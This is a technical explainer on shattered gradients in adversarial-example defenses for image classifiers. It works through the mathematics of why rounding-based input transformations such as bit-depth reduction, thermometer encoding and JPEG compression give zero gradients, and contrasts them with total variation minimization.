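# Shattered gradients from non-differentiable input transformations in adversarial defenses

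## What is a shattered gradient?

A shattered gradient is a gradient that is missing or incorrect because some step of a machine-learning system is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave the term this meaning in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Some of those defenses apply an operation such as JPEG compression to an image before classifying it. Standard attacks follow gradients, so an operation that shatters the gradient stops them and can make the classifier look far more secure than it is.

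### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a probability for each label in a fixed set. The image is stored as a list of numbers, one for each color channel of each pixel. A 32-by-32 color image, the size used in the common test set CIFAR-10, has 3,072 of them. When f is a neural network, it is a chain of many simple functions called layers, and θ denotes all their adjustable parameters.

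A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on an image x whose true label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that f gives to y. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ, and adjusts θ to lower the loss. An attacker keeps θ fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. This gradient contains, for each of the 3,072 input values, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. If the number for a pixel's red channel is positive, raising that red value slightly makes the classifier do slightly worse.

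### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example for the original x if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong, where D measures distance and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The definition assumes that changes within the budget leave the true label unchanged, so ε has to be small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that if pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly gray, and no classifier can be robust to this attack.

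Two distances recur in this literature. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 of the 255 gray levels. This budget also appears as 8, 8/256 or 0.031. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can use the same budget for a few large changes or many small ones. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. With that ℓ2 budget, an attacker could instead change three values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest untouched.

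Raw ℓ2 distances grow with image size, so many papers normalize them. Athalye and colleagues, for example, report a root-mean-square change. Others normalize differently, so two ℓ2 budgets can be compared only if you know how each was normalized.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why changes this small can matter, using a purely linear model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, that is about 96m, whereas moving a single value by ε would typically add 0.03m. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly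 enough for the same method to work.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, is a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so every input value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in x, no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget could raise it more. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one neural network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way.

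Over the whole of the allowed region the loss usually bends, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, the gradient is taken at xₜ, and α is the step size. The projection Π brings the result back into the allowed region. Under ℓ∞, it clips each value to within ε of the original. Mądry and colleagues usually start from a random point inside the region. On CIFAR-10 they set ε to 8 gray levels and α to 2, taking 7 steps when training a network and up to 20 when testing it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for defenses.

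Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, would find much better solutions than PGD does. The conjecture doesn't cover attacks that get a direction from something other than the network's own gradient, and much of the trouble with shattered gradients comes from forgetting this.

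Both formulas contain ∇ₓL, and software obtains it by backpropagation. The program first runs the system forward from the image to the loss. It then works backward and multiplies together the derivatives of all the steps, as the chain rule of calculus prescribes. If the image x becomes a, a becomes b, and b determines the loss, then

dL/dx = dL/db · db/da · da/dx

The gradient is a product of factors, one for each step between the pixels and the loss. If one factor is zero, the product is zero and neither formula changes the image. If one factor is undefined, the product can't be computed. If one factor is wrong, the attack moves the image in a wrong direction. Both formulas use only the sign of each entry, so a very small gradient still works if its signs are right.

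### The composite classifier and the attacker's knowledge

The defenses discussed here apply an input transformation g, fixed or random, to the image before the network f classifies it, forming a composite classifier f(g(x)). Designers generally choose g so that g(x) ≈ x, because ordinary images should remain recognizable.

The attacker supplies x′, and the budget limits the distance between x′ and x. It does not limit the distance between g(x′) and g(x). An adversarial example for the composite is therefore any x′ within ε of x for which f(g(x′)) is wrong, and the composite is what an evaluator has to attack. Testing it only on images that someone crafted against f alone leaves the main question open. The chain rule gives the gradient the attacker needs:

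∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(θ, z, y), with z = g(x)

J(x) is the Jacobian of g, the table of derivatives of each output of g with respect to each input. Athalye and colleagues note that when g is smooth, differentiating through the combined system is often enough to defeat the defense. When g involves something like rounding, the gradient breaks because of J(x).

How much the attacker knows also matters. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Researchers use these terms loosely. For Athalye and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the network and the defense, but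 if the defense is randomized, the attacker knows only the distribution of its test-time random draws, not the draws themselves. Carlini and colleagues accept keeping such draws secret because a defender can replace them at will. They reject keeping the method itself secret, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defense is complete, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the agreed budget and access. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited value, because existing attacks were tuned on existing defenses and may not work properly on a new one.

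The main rival to input transformations is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, with their correct labels, as it goes along. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data and δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images after normal training, so the resistance had a price. NIST still counted adversarial training among the most promising mitigations in 2025.

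### Masked, obfuscated and shattered gradients

Gradient masking is the broadest term for a missing or useless gradient. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) coined it in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for techniques that produce a model without "useful gradients". Their example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an attacker no gradient to follow because it labels an input by looking up the most similar training example.

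They also showed why masking fails as a defense. Their black-box attacker sees only the labels that the target assigns to chosen inputs, trains a substitute network to imitate those labels, and crafts adversarial examples using the substitute's gradients, which it can compute. Many of these examples fool the target too. In one test, the target was a digit classifier adversarially trained with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.15. At an attack budget of 0.3, examples made from the target's own gradient succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples made from the substitute's succeeded 38.54%. The attacker with less information did nearly four times as well, which makes sense only if the target's gradient was misleading.

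In that case the network learned to mask its gradients, although nothing non-differentiable had been built into it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains that training against a one-step attack can minimize its objective in two ways. Either no nearby input produces a high loss, or the loss surface bends so that the one-step attack picks weak perturbations while harmful ones remain. Masking is not limited to neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with a gradient-free attack on several kinds of kernel classifier and found signs of masking in one of them.

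Athalye and colleagues wanted a narrower term for defenses whose very construction guarantees masking, and called this obfuscated gradients. The word suggests intent, but they apply it to accidental cases as well. They divide obfuscated gradients into three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect, through a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability. Athalye and colleagues also count defenses made of differentiable operations if following the gradient does not lead to a high loss overall.
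- Stochastic gradients arise when the defense randomizes the network or the input, so that a gradient from a single random draw is a poor estimate of the true one.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defense runs a long loop of computation, often many passes through a neural network, and the product of so many derivatives shrinks toward nothing or blows up.

A defense can belong to more than one kind. Image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of other pictures, is both non-differentiable and random. Among nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined from a single 2018 conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. (The phrase has another use: Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, mean by it that gradients in very deep networks come to resemble white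 noise, which is a difficulty in training and has nothing to do with attackers.)

### Finding no adversarial example, and there being none

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, imagine changing a classifier that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" so that it reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the image now leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. But the classifier still gives every image the same label as before, so the same adversarial examples exist, and the attacker just can't use this gradient to find them.

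Robustness depends on the worst perturbation in the allowed region, and Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain a given attack has found it. PGD returns some perturbation, whose loss may be well below the maximum. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower that bound. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) warn that a defense may improve measured robustness without reducing the true risk. They reduced the accuracy of several published defenses to nearly zero using attacks that need no gradient.

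Suppose PGD fails on 60 of 100 test images. If the gradient is sound and the attack converged, robust accuracy may be near 60%, though this result doesn't prove it. If the gradient is shattered, the attack barely searched for adversarial examples, and robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

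## Why does rounding produce a gradient of zero?

Changing a number slightly before rounding it usually leaves the result exactly the same, so the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Bit-depth reduction, thermometer encoding and JPEG compression each contain a rounding step or something equivalent to one. Every path from the pixels to the loss passes through that step, so the gradient of the whole composite classifier with respect to the pixels is also zero almost everywhere.

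### The chain rule for f(g(x))

For a single input value xᵢ, with z = g(x) as before, the chain rule for the composite reads

∂L/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂L/∂zⱼ) · (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)

In each term, the left factor depends on the network, and the right factor depends only on the transformation. Suppose xᵢ affects two of the zⱼ, and the network's derivatives with respect to them are 5 and −3. The sum is then 5 · ∂z₁/∂xᵢ − 3 · ∂z₂/∂xᵢ. If g rounds, ∂z₁/∂xᵢ and ∂z₂/∂xᵢ are both zero, so the sum is zero. Retraining the network or using a larger one changes only the left factors, so the gradient stays zero.

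With a zero gradient, PGD stays at its starting point however many steps it takes. If that point is chosen at random within the perturbation budget, the evaluator measures accuracy on images with random noise added. Some designers saw the missing gradient as an advantage. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo et al., 2018) attributes the strength of total variation minimization and image quilting partly to their "non-differentiable nature".

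The zero itself follows from the definition of a derivative. The derivative of round(v) is the limit of

(round(v + h) − round(v)) / h

as h shrinks toward zero. Take v = 2.3. For any h smaller than 0.2 in size, round(2.3 + h) is 2, the numerator is exactly 0, and so is the quotient. The same argument works for every v that does not lie exactly halfway between two whole numbers.

At v = 2.5 the argument fails. If halves round up, round(2.5) is 3, but round(2.5 + h) is 2 for any small negative h. The numerator is then −1 and the quotient is 1/|h|, which grows without limit as h approaches 0. For small positive h the quotient is 0, so the derivative at 2.5 is undefined. Mathematicians say that such a function has zero derivative "almost everywhere", because the exceptions are isolated points and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one.

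Rounding stops gradient attacks because it is flat between its thresholds. The isolated points where it has no derivative do little harm. Most image networks contain the function max(0, v), which has no derivative at v = 0, and gradient attacks still work well against them. The function has slope 1 when v is positive, so useful gradient information gets through for about half of all values. Rounding has slope 0 on both sides of every threshold. The term "non-differentiable" can mislead because it covers both functions.

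Rounding the input before it reaches the network makes the loss a step function, which is constant between rounding thresholds and can jump at them. The gradient is therefore zero on each step, and it gives an attacker no information about how far away the next threshold is or whether the loss rises or falls there. A zero gradient normally suggests a peak, a valley or a plateau, where small changes to the input make little difference, but here a small change that crosses a threshold can change the loss abruptly.

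### Bit-depth reduction

Bit depth is the number of bits that store each input value. With 8 bits, a value can take 2⁸ = 256 levels, and a color pixel with three such values can take about 16.8 million colors. Bit-depth reduction keeps only b bits. For an input value x between 0 and 1,

g(x) = round(x · (2ᵇ − 1)) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduce color depth to b bits, for b from 1 to 7, by multiplying each pixel value by 2ᵇ − 1, rounding to a whole number and dividing by 2ᵇ − 1. The factor is 2ᵇ − 1 because one of the 2ᵇ levels is zero. The output stays on the input's 0-to-1 scale, so the network needs no change. They reasoned that images carry far more color depth than anyone needs to recognize what is in them, and that the surplus gives an attacker room to alter the image. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly. Their CIFAR-10 network classified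 94.84% of unaltered images correctly at full depth and 93.11% at 4 bits. On handwritten digits, reducing the images to black and white lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

With b = 3, there are 8 possible outputs, separated by 7 equal steps of 255/7 ≈ 36.4 gray levels. They are 0, 36.4, 72.9, 109.3, 145.7, 182.1, 218.6 and 255. Three neighboring gray levels are rounded as follows.

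| Input gray level | Multiplied by 7/255 | Rounded | Output gray level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.471 | 2 | 72.9 |
| 91 | 2.498 | 2 | 72.9 |
| 92 | 2.525 | 3 | 109.3 |

All 37 gray levels from 55 to 91 become 72.9. The next threshold is at about 91.07, where the output jumps by 36.4. The derivative is zero at 90, 91 and 92, because a small enough change to any of these inputs leaves the output unchanged.

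The output does depend on the input. As x goes from 0 to 255, so does the output, so on average it rises by one gray level per gray level of input. But the whole rise happens in seven jumps, and a derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of a point. An attacker who tried 92 instead of 91 would change the network's input by 36.4 gray levels, even though the derivative at 91 is zero.

The derivative is undefined at the thresholds, but no pixel value in a stored 8-bit image equals a threshold. In gray levels, the thresholds are 255 · (2k + 1) / (2 · (2ᵇ − 1)) for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The numerator is odd and the denominator is even, so no threshold is a whole number, while 8-bit pixel values always are. An attack in progress uses fractional pixel values, which could equal a threshold, but the chance is negligible, so the gradient of bit-depth reduction is almost always zero in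 practice.

The gradient is exactly zero however many bits the rounding keeps. Reducing an image to 1 bit leaves a single threshold in the middle and turns the picture black and white. Reducing it to 7 bits moves no pixel by more than about one gray level, which nobody would notice. A defense can therefore stop PGD completely with a transformation that barely changes the image, so a rise in accuracy under PGD can't measure how much adversarial perturbation the transformation has removed.

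Xu and colleagues give an extreme example of a change that the gradient does not reflect. Suppose a defender reduces images to 1 bit, with the cutoff at 0.5, and an attacker submits a picture in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51. The picture looks uniformly gray to a person, but rounding makes each pixel fully black or fully white, so the attacker can make the result any black-and-white picture. The two gray values differ by about 5 of 255 levels, and the derivative of the rounding function is zero at both. This is one reason Xu and colleagues advise against using bit-depth reduction alone as a defense. They propose running the network on both the original and the reduced image and rejecting the input if the two predictions differ too much.

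They also tested median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. The output equals one of the pixels in the window, so its derivative is 1 with respect to that pixel and 0 with respect to the others, except where two pixels tie for the median and the derivative is undefined. Part of the network's gradient therefore still reaches the image. Median smoothing discards a lot of information, but it does not make the loss piecewise constant as rounding does.

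### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) changed the format in which the network receives each pixel. They started from Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples and wanted a format that breaks the linearity.

An l-level thermometer code replaces one input value x, between 0 and 1, by a list of l zeros and ones. Entry k of the list is

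τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

for k from 1 to l. With ten levels the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The value 0.66 exceeds the first six and no others, so its code is 1111110000. The ones fill up from the left as the value rises, like mercury in a thermometer. This is the notation that Athalye and colleagues use. Buckman and colleagues order the bits the other way round, with the ones at the end, which makes no difference to anything said here about gradients.

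This code differs from two other ways of coding a pixel, scalar quantization and one-hot coding. Scalar quantization, such as bit-depth reduction, keeps a single number but allows it fewer values. A one-hot code has one entry for each bucket of values, with a 1 in the entry for the pixel's bucket and 0s elsewhere. The table below compares the three schemes with ten buckets, using the middle of each bucket for scalar quantization.

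| Pixel value | Scalar quantization | One-hot code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.05 | 1000000000 | 0000000000 |
| 0.56 | 0.55 | 0000010000 | 1111100000 |
| 0.66 | 0.65 | 0000001000 | 1111110000 |

Any two different one-hot codes differ in exactly two entries, so the code for 0.66 is as far from the code for 0.56 as it is from the code for 0.06. One-hot encoding therefore loses the order of the values, and the network would have to learn from data that 0.56 is closer to 0.66 than 0.06 is. The thermometer code keeps the order, since the codes for 0.56 and 0.66 differ in one entry and those for 0.06 and 0.66 differ in six.

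Scalar quantization also keeps the order, but it leaves the input as a single number. The network's first layer multiplies that number by one weight, so the pixel's contribution to the sum is linear in its brightness, apart from the small steps caused by rounding. In a thermometer code, each entry has its own weight, and the pixel contributes the sum of the weights whose entries are on. If the first three weights are 1, 1 and −3, a pixel at 0.25 contributes 2 and a pixel at 0.35 contributes −1. The network can therefore learn a response that rises and falls with brightness in any pattern the number of levels allows. Buckman and colleagues present evidence that networks with this input learn less linear decision boundaries.

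Whatever its effect on learning, the encoding removes the gradient. Each entry is a step function of the pixel. Entry 7 is 0 for every x up to 0.7 and 1 for every x above it, so its derivative is 0 on both sides and undefined at 0.7. There is no call to a rounding function, but a comparison with a threshold has the same flat stretches and the same jump. The chain rule for one pixel becomes

∂L/∂x = Σₖ (∂L/∂τₖ) · (∂τₖ/∂x)

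and every right-hand factor is zero. For a CIFAR-10 image the ten-level code turns 3,072 input values into 30,720 entries. The Jacobian of the encoding has about 94 million entries, all of them zero except where a pixel sits exactly on a threshold.

The network's derivatives with respect to its encoded input may still be informative. Suppose that a pixel has the value 0.69 and that the derivative of the loss with respect to entry 7 of its encoding is large and positive. This suggests that turning entry 7 on would raise the loss, and an attacker could do so by increasing the pixel by just over 0.01, or about 3 gray levels. But the pixel's gradient is zero, because the chain rule multiplies the network's derivative by the derivative of the rounding step, which is zero.

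An undefined derivative is more likely to come up here than with bit-depth reduction. With ten levels, the thresholds 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 correspond to gray levels 51, 102, 153 and 204, which ordinary 8-bit images contain. At gray level 51, the second entry is off, and any increase, however small, turns it on. The derivative does not exist there, so any number a program returns for it is meaningless.

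Unlike the other transformations, thermometer encoding produces an output that does not resemble its input. A 3-bit image still looks like the original, so g(x) ≈ x, but thermometer encoding turns each number into a list of ten zeros and ones. An attacker who wants a substitute for the missing derivative therefore has to construct one that fits the encoding.

### JPEG compression

JPEG takes more steps than the two calculations already described, and nearly all of them are smooth. A defense based on JPEG compresses and decompresses the image before classification, so g consists of an encoder followed by a decoder. The table lists the operations in order.

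| Step | What it does | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Color conversion | Multiplies red, green and blue by a 3×3 matrix and adds offsets, giving one brightness and two color values | Constant, such as 0.299 from red to brightness |
| Chroma subsampling (optional) | Averages the color values over each 2×2 group of pixels | 1/4 for each pixel in the group |
| Level shift and blocks | Subtracts 128 and cuts each channel into 8×8 blocks | 1 |
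| Discrete cosine transform (DCT) | Turns the 64 values of a block into 64 weighted sums | Constant weights |
| Division | Divides each sum by its entry Q in a quantization table | 1/Q |
| Rounding | Rounds to the nearest whole number | 0, undefined halfway between whole numbers |
| Lossless coding and decoding | Stores the whole numbers and recovers them exactly | No effect |
| Multiplication | Multiplies each number by the same Q | Q |
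| Inverse DCT | Rebuilds the 64 values and adds 128 | Constant weights |
| Clamping | Cuts values off at 0 and 255 | 1 inside the range, 0 outside |
| Upsampling and color conversion | Restores the color values to full size and converts to red, green and blue | Constant |

Luo, Talebi and colleagues (2020) note in *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* that color conversion and the DCT are matrix multiplications, so their derivatives are well defined, and that rounding is the step with zero derivative. In a thesis on tuning JPEG for vision networks, Reich diagrams the pipeline and marks every step before and after quantization as differentiable. He leaves out the lossless coding because it doesn't change the decoded image.

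Chroma subsampling also shows that an operation can lose information without losing its gradient. It replaces four color values with their average, and no decoder can recover the original four. But averaging is a smooth function, and its derivative with respect to each of the four values is 1/4.

The DCT re-expresses a block as a mixture of wave patterns, from flat to finely striped. If s is the 8×8 block after the level shift, the coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

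S(v, u) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ s(y, x) · cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

where the sum runs over all 64 positions, and C is 1/√2 for frequency zero and 1 otherwise. For u = v = 0 both cosines are 1, and the formula reduces to the sum of the 64 values divided by 8, which is 8 times their average. This first coefficient therefore records the average brightness of the block.

Each coefficient has its own divisor. The standard's example table for brightness has 16 in the top left corner, for the average, and 99 in the bottom right corner, for the finest pattern, but software may use other tables. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, explain that fine patterns get larger divisors because people notice their loss less. With a divisor of 99, any coefficient between −49.5 and 49.5 becomes 0, and the pattern disappears from the block. This attracted defenders to JPEG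 because they hoped that adversarial perturbations consisted largely of such fine detail and that compression would delete them.

A block with an average brightness of 132.875 has an average of 4.875 after the level shift, so its first coefficient is 39. Dividing by 16 gives 2.44, which rounds to 2, and the decoder multiplies 2 by 16 to get 32. If the coefficient were 41, dividing by 16 would give 2.56, which rounds to 3, and the decoder would get 48. The two blocks differ in average brightness by a quarter of a gray level before encoding, but by 2 gray levels across all 64 pixels after decoding.

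If an attacker raises any single pixel of the first block by one gray level, the coefficient rises by an eighth, to 39.125, and still decodes to 32. Raising nine pixels by one gray level each lifts the coefficient to 40.125, which decodes to 48. A gradient measures only the effect of vanishingly small changes, so it does not show that the nine changes together would alter the decoded value.

The chain rule for the coefficient shows where the zero enters. The decoded value is Q · round(S/Q), and its derivative with respect to S is

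Q · round′(S/Q) · (1/Q) = round′(S/Q) = 0

The division and the multiplication cancel, so the derivative would be 1 without the rounding. For the red value of a single pixel, one path to the output runs through the first brightness coefficient and has the factors 0.299 · 1/8 · 1/16 · 0 · 16 · 1/8 · 1, where the 0 is the derivative of the rounding. This red value can influence 192 coefficients across the three channels, and every path through them contains such a zero.

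The same holds for the whole image at once. Collect the steps before the rounding in a matrix B and the steps after it in a matrix A. Leaving aside the clamping, which can only add more zeros, the Jacobian of JPEG is

J = A · D · B

where D is a diagonal matrix holding the derivatives of the individual roundings. A and B are full of useful numbers. D is zero, so J is zero.

Raising the compression quality makes the steps narrower, but they remain flat, so the gradient is still zero. Encoders scale the table by a factor that depends on a quality setting q. In Shin and Song's version, the factor is 50/q for q below 50 and 2 − q/50 from 50 upward. A divisor of 16 therefore stays 16 at quality 50, drops to 8 at quality 75 and would be 3.2 at quality 90. According to the ITU, halving its example tables usually gives an image nearly indistinguishable from the source.

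Real encoders also contain a few smaller discontinuities. A JPEG file stores the quantization table as whole numbers, so a standard encoder rounds an entry of 3.2 down to 3 and keeps every entry between 1 and 255. Reich and Debnath (2024), in *Differentiable JPEG*, found that earlier approximations left out these details and so matched real JPEG poorly at strong compression. The details matter for reproducing the output exactly, but they have little effect on the gradient with respect to the image, because the table is the same for every image at a fixed quality setting. The clamping of pixel values does depend on the image, but it changes only values outside the allowed range.

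The zero gradient comes from the arithmetic of rounding, so it also causes problems in work unrelated to attacks or defenses. Luo and colleagues wanted to improve JPEG quantization tables by using gradient descent to balance file size against image quality and classification accuracy. They couldn't train through the rounding, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024), which proposes building JPEG-style quantization into image classifiers, lists several earlier workarounds for the "non-differentiability and zero derivative problems of JPEG quantization".

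### The JPEG gradient, measured

*MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, April 2026) contains a direct measurement. Its method protects photographs of faces by adding a small perturbation before the owner publishes them, so that an image generator fine-tuned on them learns the face badly. Social media platforms compress uploads, so the perturbation has to survive JPEG, and Fardin and colleagues needed a gradient through the compression to design one that does.

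They computed the gradient of their loss with respect to the input image in two ways. In the first, they differentiated standard JPEG without modifying it. In the second, they still rounded on the forward pass but treated the derivative of rounding as 1 on the backward pass. For each, they recorded the gradient's norm, which is its overall length and is zero only if every entry is zero, and counted the pixels with a nonzero gradient.

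| JPEG quality | Gradient norm, standard JPEG | Gradient norm, rounding skipped backward | Pixels with nonzero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.000 | about 10⁹ | 0% against 100% |
| 75 | 0.000 | about 10⁷ | 0% against 100% |
| 50 | 0.000 | about 10⁴ | 0% against 100% |

No pixel had a nonzero gradient, so the norm is exactly zero and not a very small number hidden by printing only three decimals. Even an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient therefore gets no information from it.

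Fardin and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept on four face images. Their loss was the denoising error of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, rather than the loss of a classifier, and the JPEG steps they list do not include chroma subsampling. These limits do not weaken the result for standard JPEG, because the zero gradient follows from the chain rule for any loss and any image, and the experiment confirms it in real software. The nonzero norms, however, depend on the generator and the scale of its loss, so the same figures should not be expected from an image classifier.

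The derivative of JPEG really is zero, and the numbers in the "skipped" column are the derivative of a different function that Fardin and colleagues substituted for it in the backward pass. The attacker also has to choose a replacement when a program returns no gradient at all, as happens when a defense calls an ordinary JPEG library from outside the machine-learning framework. A nonzero gradient for every pixel shows that information now reaches the image, but the attacker has to run the attack on the real system, with rounding in place, to learn whether the gradient points in a useful direction.

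## What goes wrong with the gradient in total variation minimization and image quilting?

Total variation minimization discards part of an image and fills it in by solving an optimization problem, while image quilting rebuilds the image from pieces of other images. Guo and colleagues proposed both defenses in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* and described both as non-differentiable, but the term fits quilting much better. Neither defense contains a rounding step, but quilting, like rounding, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Total variation minimization has a useful derivative for the most part, but the usual code doesn't compute it.

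### Total variation minimization

The method draws a random X, either 0 or 1 with equal probability, for every value in the image x. It keeps the values where X = 1 and drops the rest. It then looks for the image z that minimizes

‖X ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the left-hand term measures how far z is from x on the kept values only. The total variation, TV(z), adds up the lengths of the differences between neighboring rows of pixels and between neighboring columns in each color channel. A flat image has a total variation of 0, and speckle raises it. Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.03, so lowering the total variation by 1 offsets up to 0.03 of extra mismatch. They solve the problem with an iterative algorithm based on the split Bregman method.

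The formula printed in their paper has (1 − X) in place of the X above, which would compare z with x only on the dropped pixels. The intended factor is X, because they write that they keep a pixel when X = 1 and that z should resemble x on the selected pixels. The error makes no practical difference at a dropout rate of one half, because X and 1 − X then have the same distribution.

Guo and colleagues expected the reconstruction to remove adversarial perturbations because these tend to be small and localized. In their sample images, the perturbation nearly disappeared from plain background areas, but the method also altered detailed areas of the image.

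### Total variation denoising has a derivative

The standard form of the problem keeps every pixel and squares the mismatch:

D(x) = the z that minimizes ½‖z − x‖₂² + μ · TV(z)

Here μ sets the strength of the smoothing. A map of this form is a proximal operator, and Cherkaoui, Sulam and Moreau (2020) treat it as one in *Learning to solve TV regularized problems with unrolled algorithms*. *On and beyond Total Variation regularisation in imaging* (2021) points out that when the penalty is convex, as total variation is, the problem has exactly one minimizer. D is therefore a well-defined function of the image.

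It is also a well-behaved one. By Moreau's theorem, which *Learning Cocoercive Conservative Denoisers via Helmholtz Decomposition for Poisson Inverse Problems* (2025) restates, the proximal operator of a convex function satisfies

‖D(x) − D(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖

for any two images x and x′. In other words it is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the output never moves further than the input did. Rounding breaks this rule, since moving a pixel from gray level 91 to 92 moved the 3-bit output by 36.4.

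By Rademacher's theorem, every Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere. That alone is little help to an attacker, because rounding is also differentiable almost everywhere, with a derivative of zero. But a Lipschitz function has no jumps, so any change in its output must show up in its derivative. If D gives different results for two images, its derivative can't be zero everywhere between them.

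Suppose μ is 3 gray levels and the total variation of two neighboring pixels is the absolute difference between their values. If the pixels are 100 and 104, they are less than 2μ apart, and the minimizer sets both to their average, 102. Raising the 100 to 101 moves both outputs to 102.5, so each output has a derivative of ½ with respect to each pixel. If the pixels are 100 and 120, they are more than 2μ apart, and each moves 3 levels toward the other, giving 103 and 117. Raising the 100 to 101 now raises only its own output, with a derivative of 1. The derivative is undefined only when the pixels are exactly 6 levels apart, where the output has a kink but stays continuous.

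Cherkaoui and colleagues derived the general formula for a signal that runs along a line. Their Jacobian is

J = L_S (L_Sᵀ L_S)⁻¹ L_Sᵀ

where each column of L_S is a signal that is 0 up to one of the jumps in the output and 1 from there on. Multiplying by J replaces each stretch where the output is flat by its average. An attacker's gradient would reach the pixels with the same averaging, blurred but not zero. Their interest was in training faster solvers, and to do so they backpropagated through this formula. It covers only one-dimensional signals, but they cite concurrent work that handles images by smoothing the penalty first.

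Guo and colleagues' version differs from D in two ways, and both weaken the guarantee a little. The mask removes the dropped values from the mismatch term, so the output doesn't depend on them and their gradient for that draw is zero. An attacker has to average over many draws to get a gradient for every pixel. For the kept values, the guarantee still holds if the mismatch is squared. If the solver fixes the kept values of z and chooses the others to minimize total variation, the minimum is a convex function of the kept values. The kept outputs are therefore a proximal operator of the kept inputs, and Moreau's theorem applies to them.

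Total variation minimization may not determine a unique value for a dropped pixel. If the pixel's neighbors in its row have output values of 103 and 107, and total variation counts absolute differences along the row, every value from 103 to 107 gives the same total, so the result depends on the solver.

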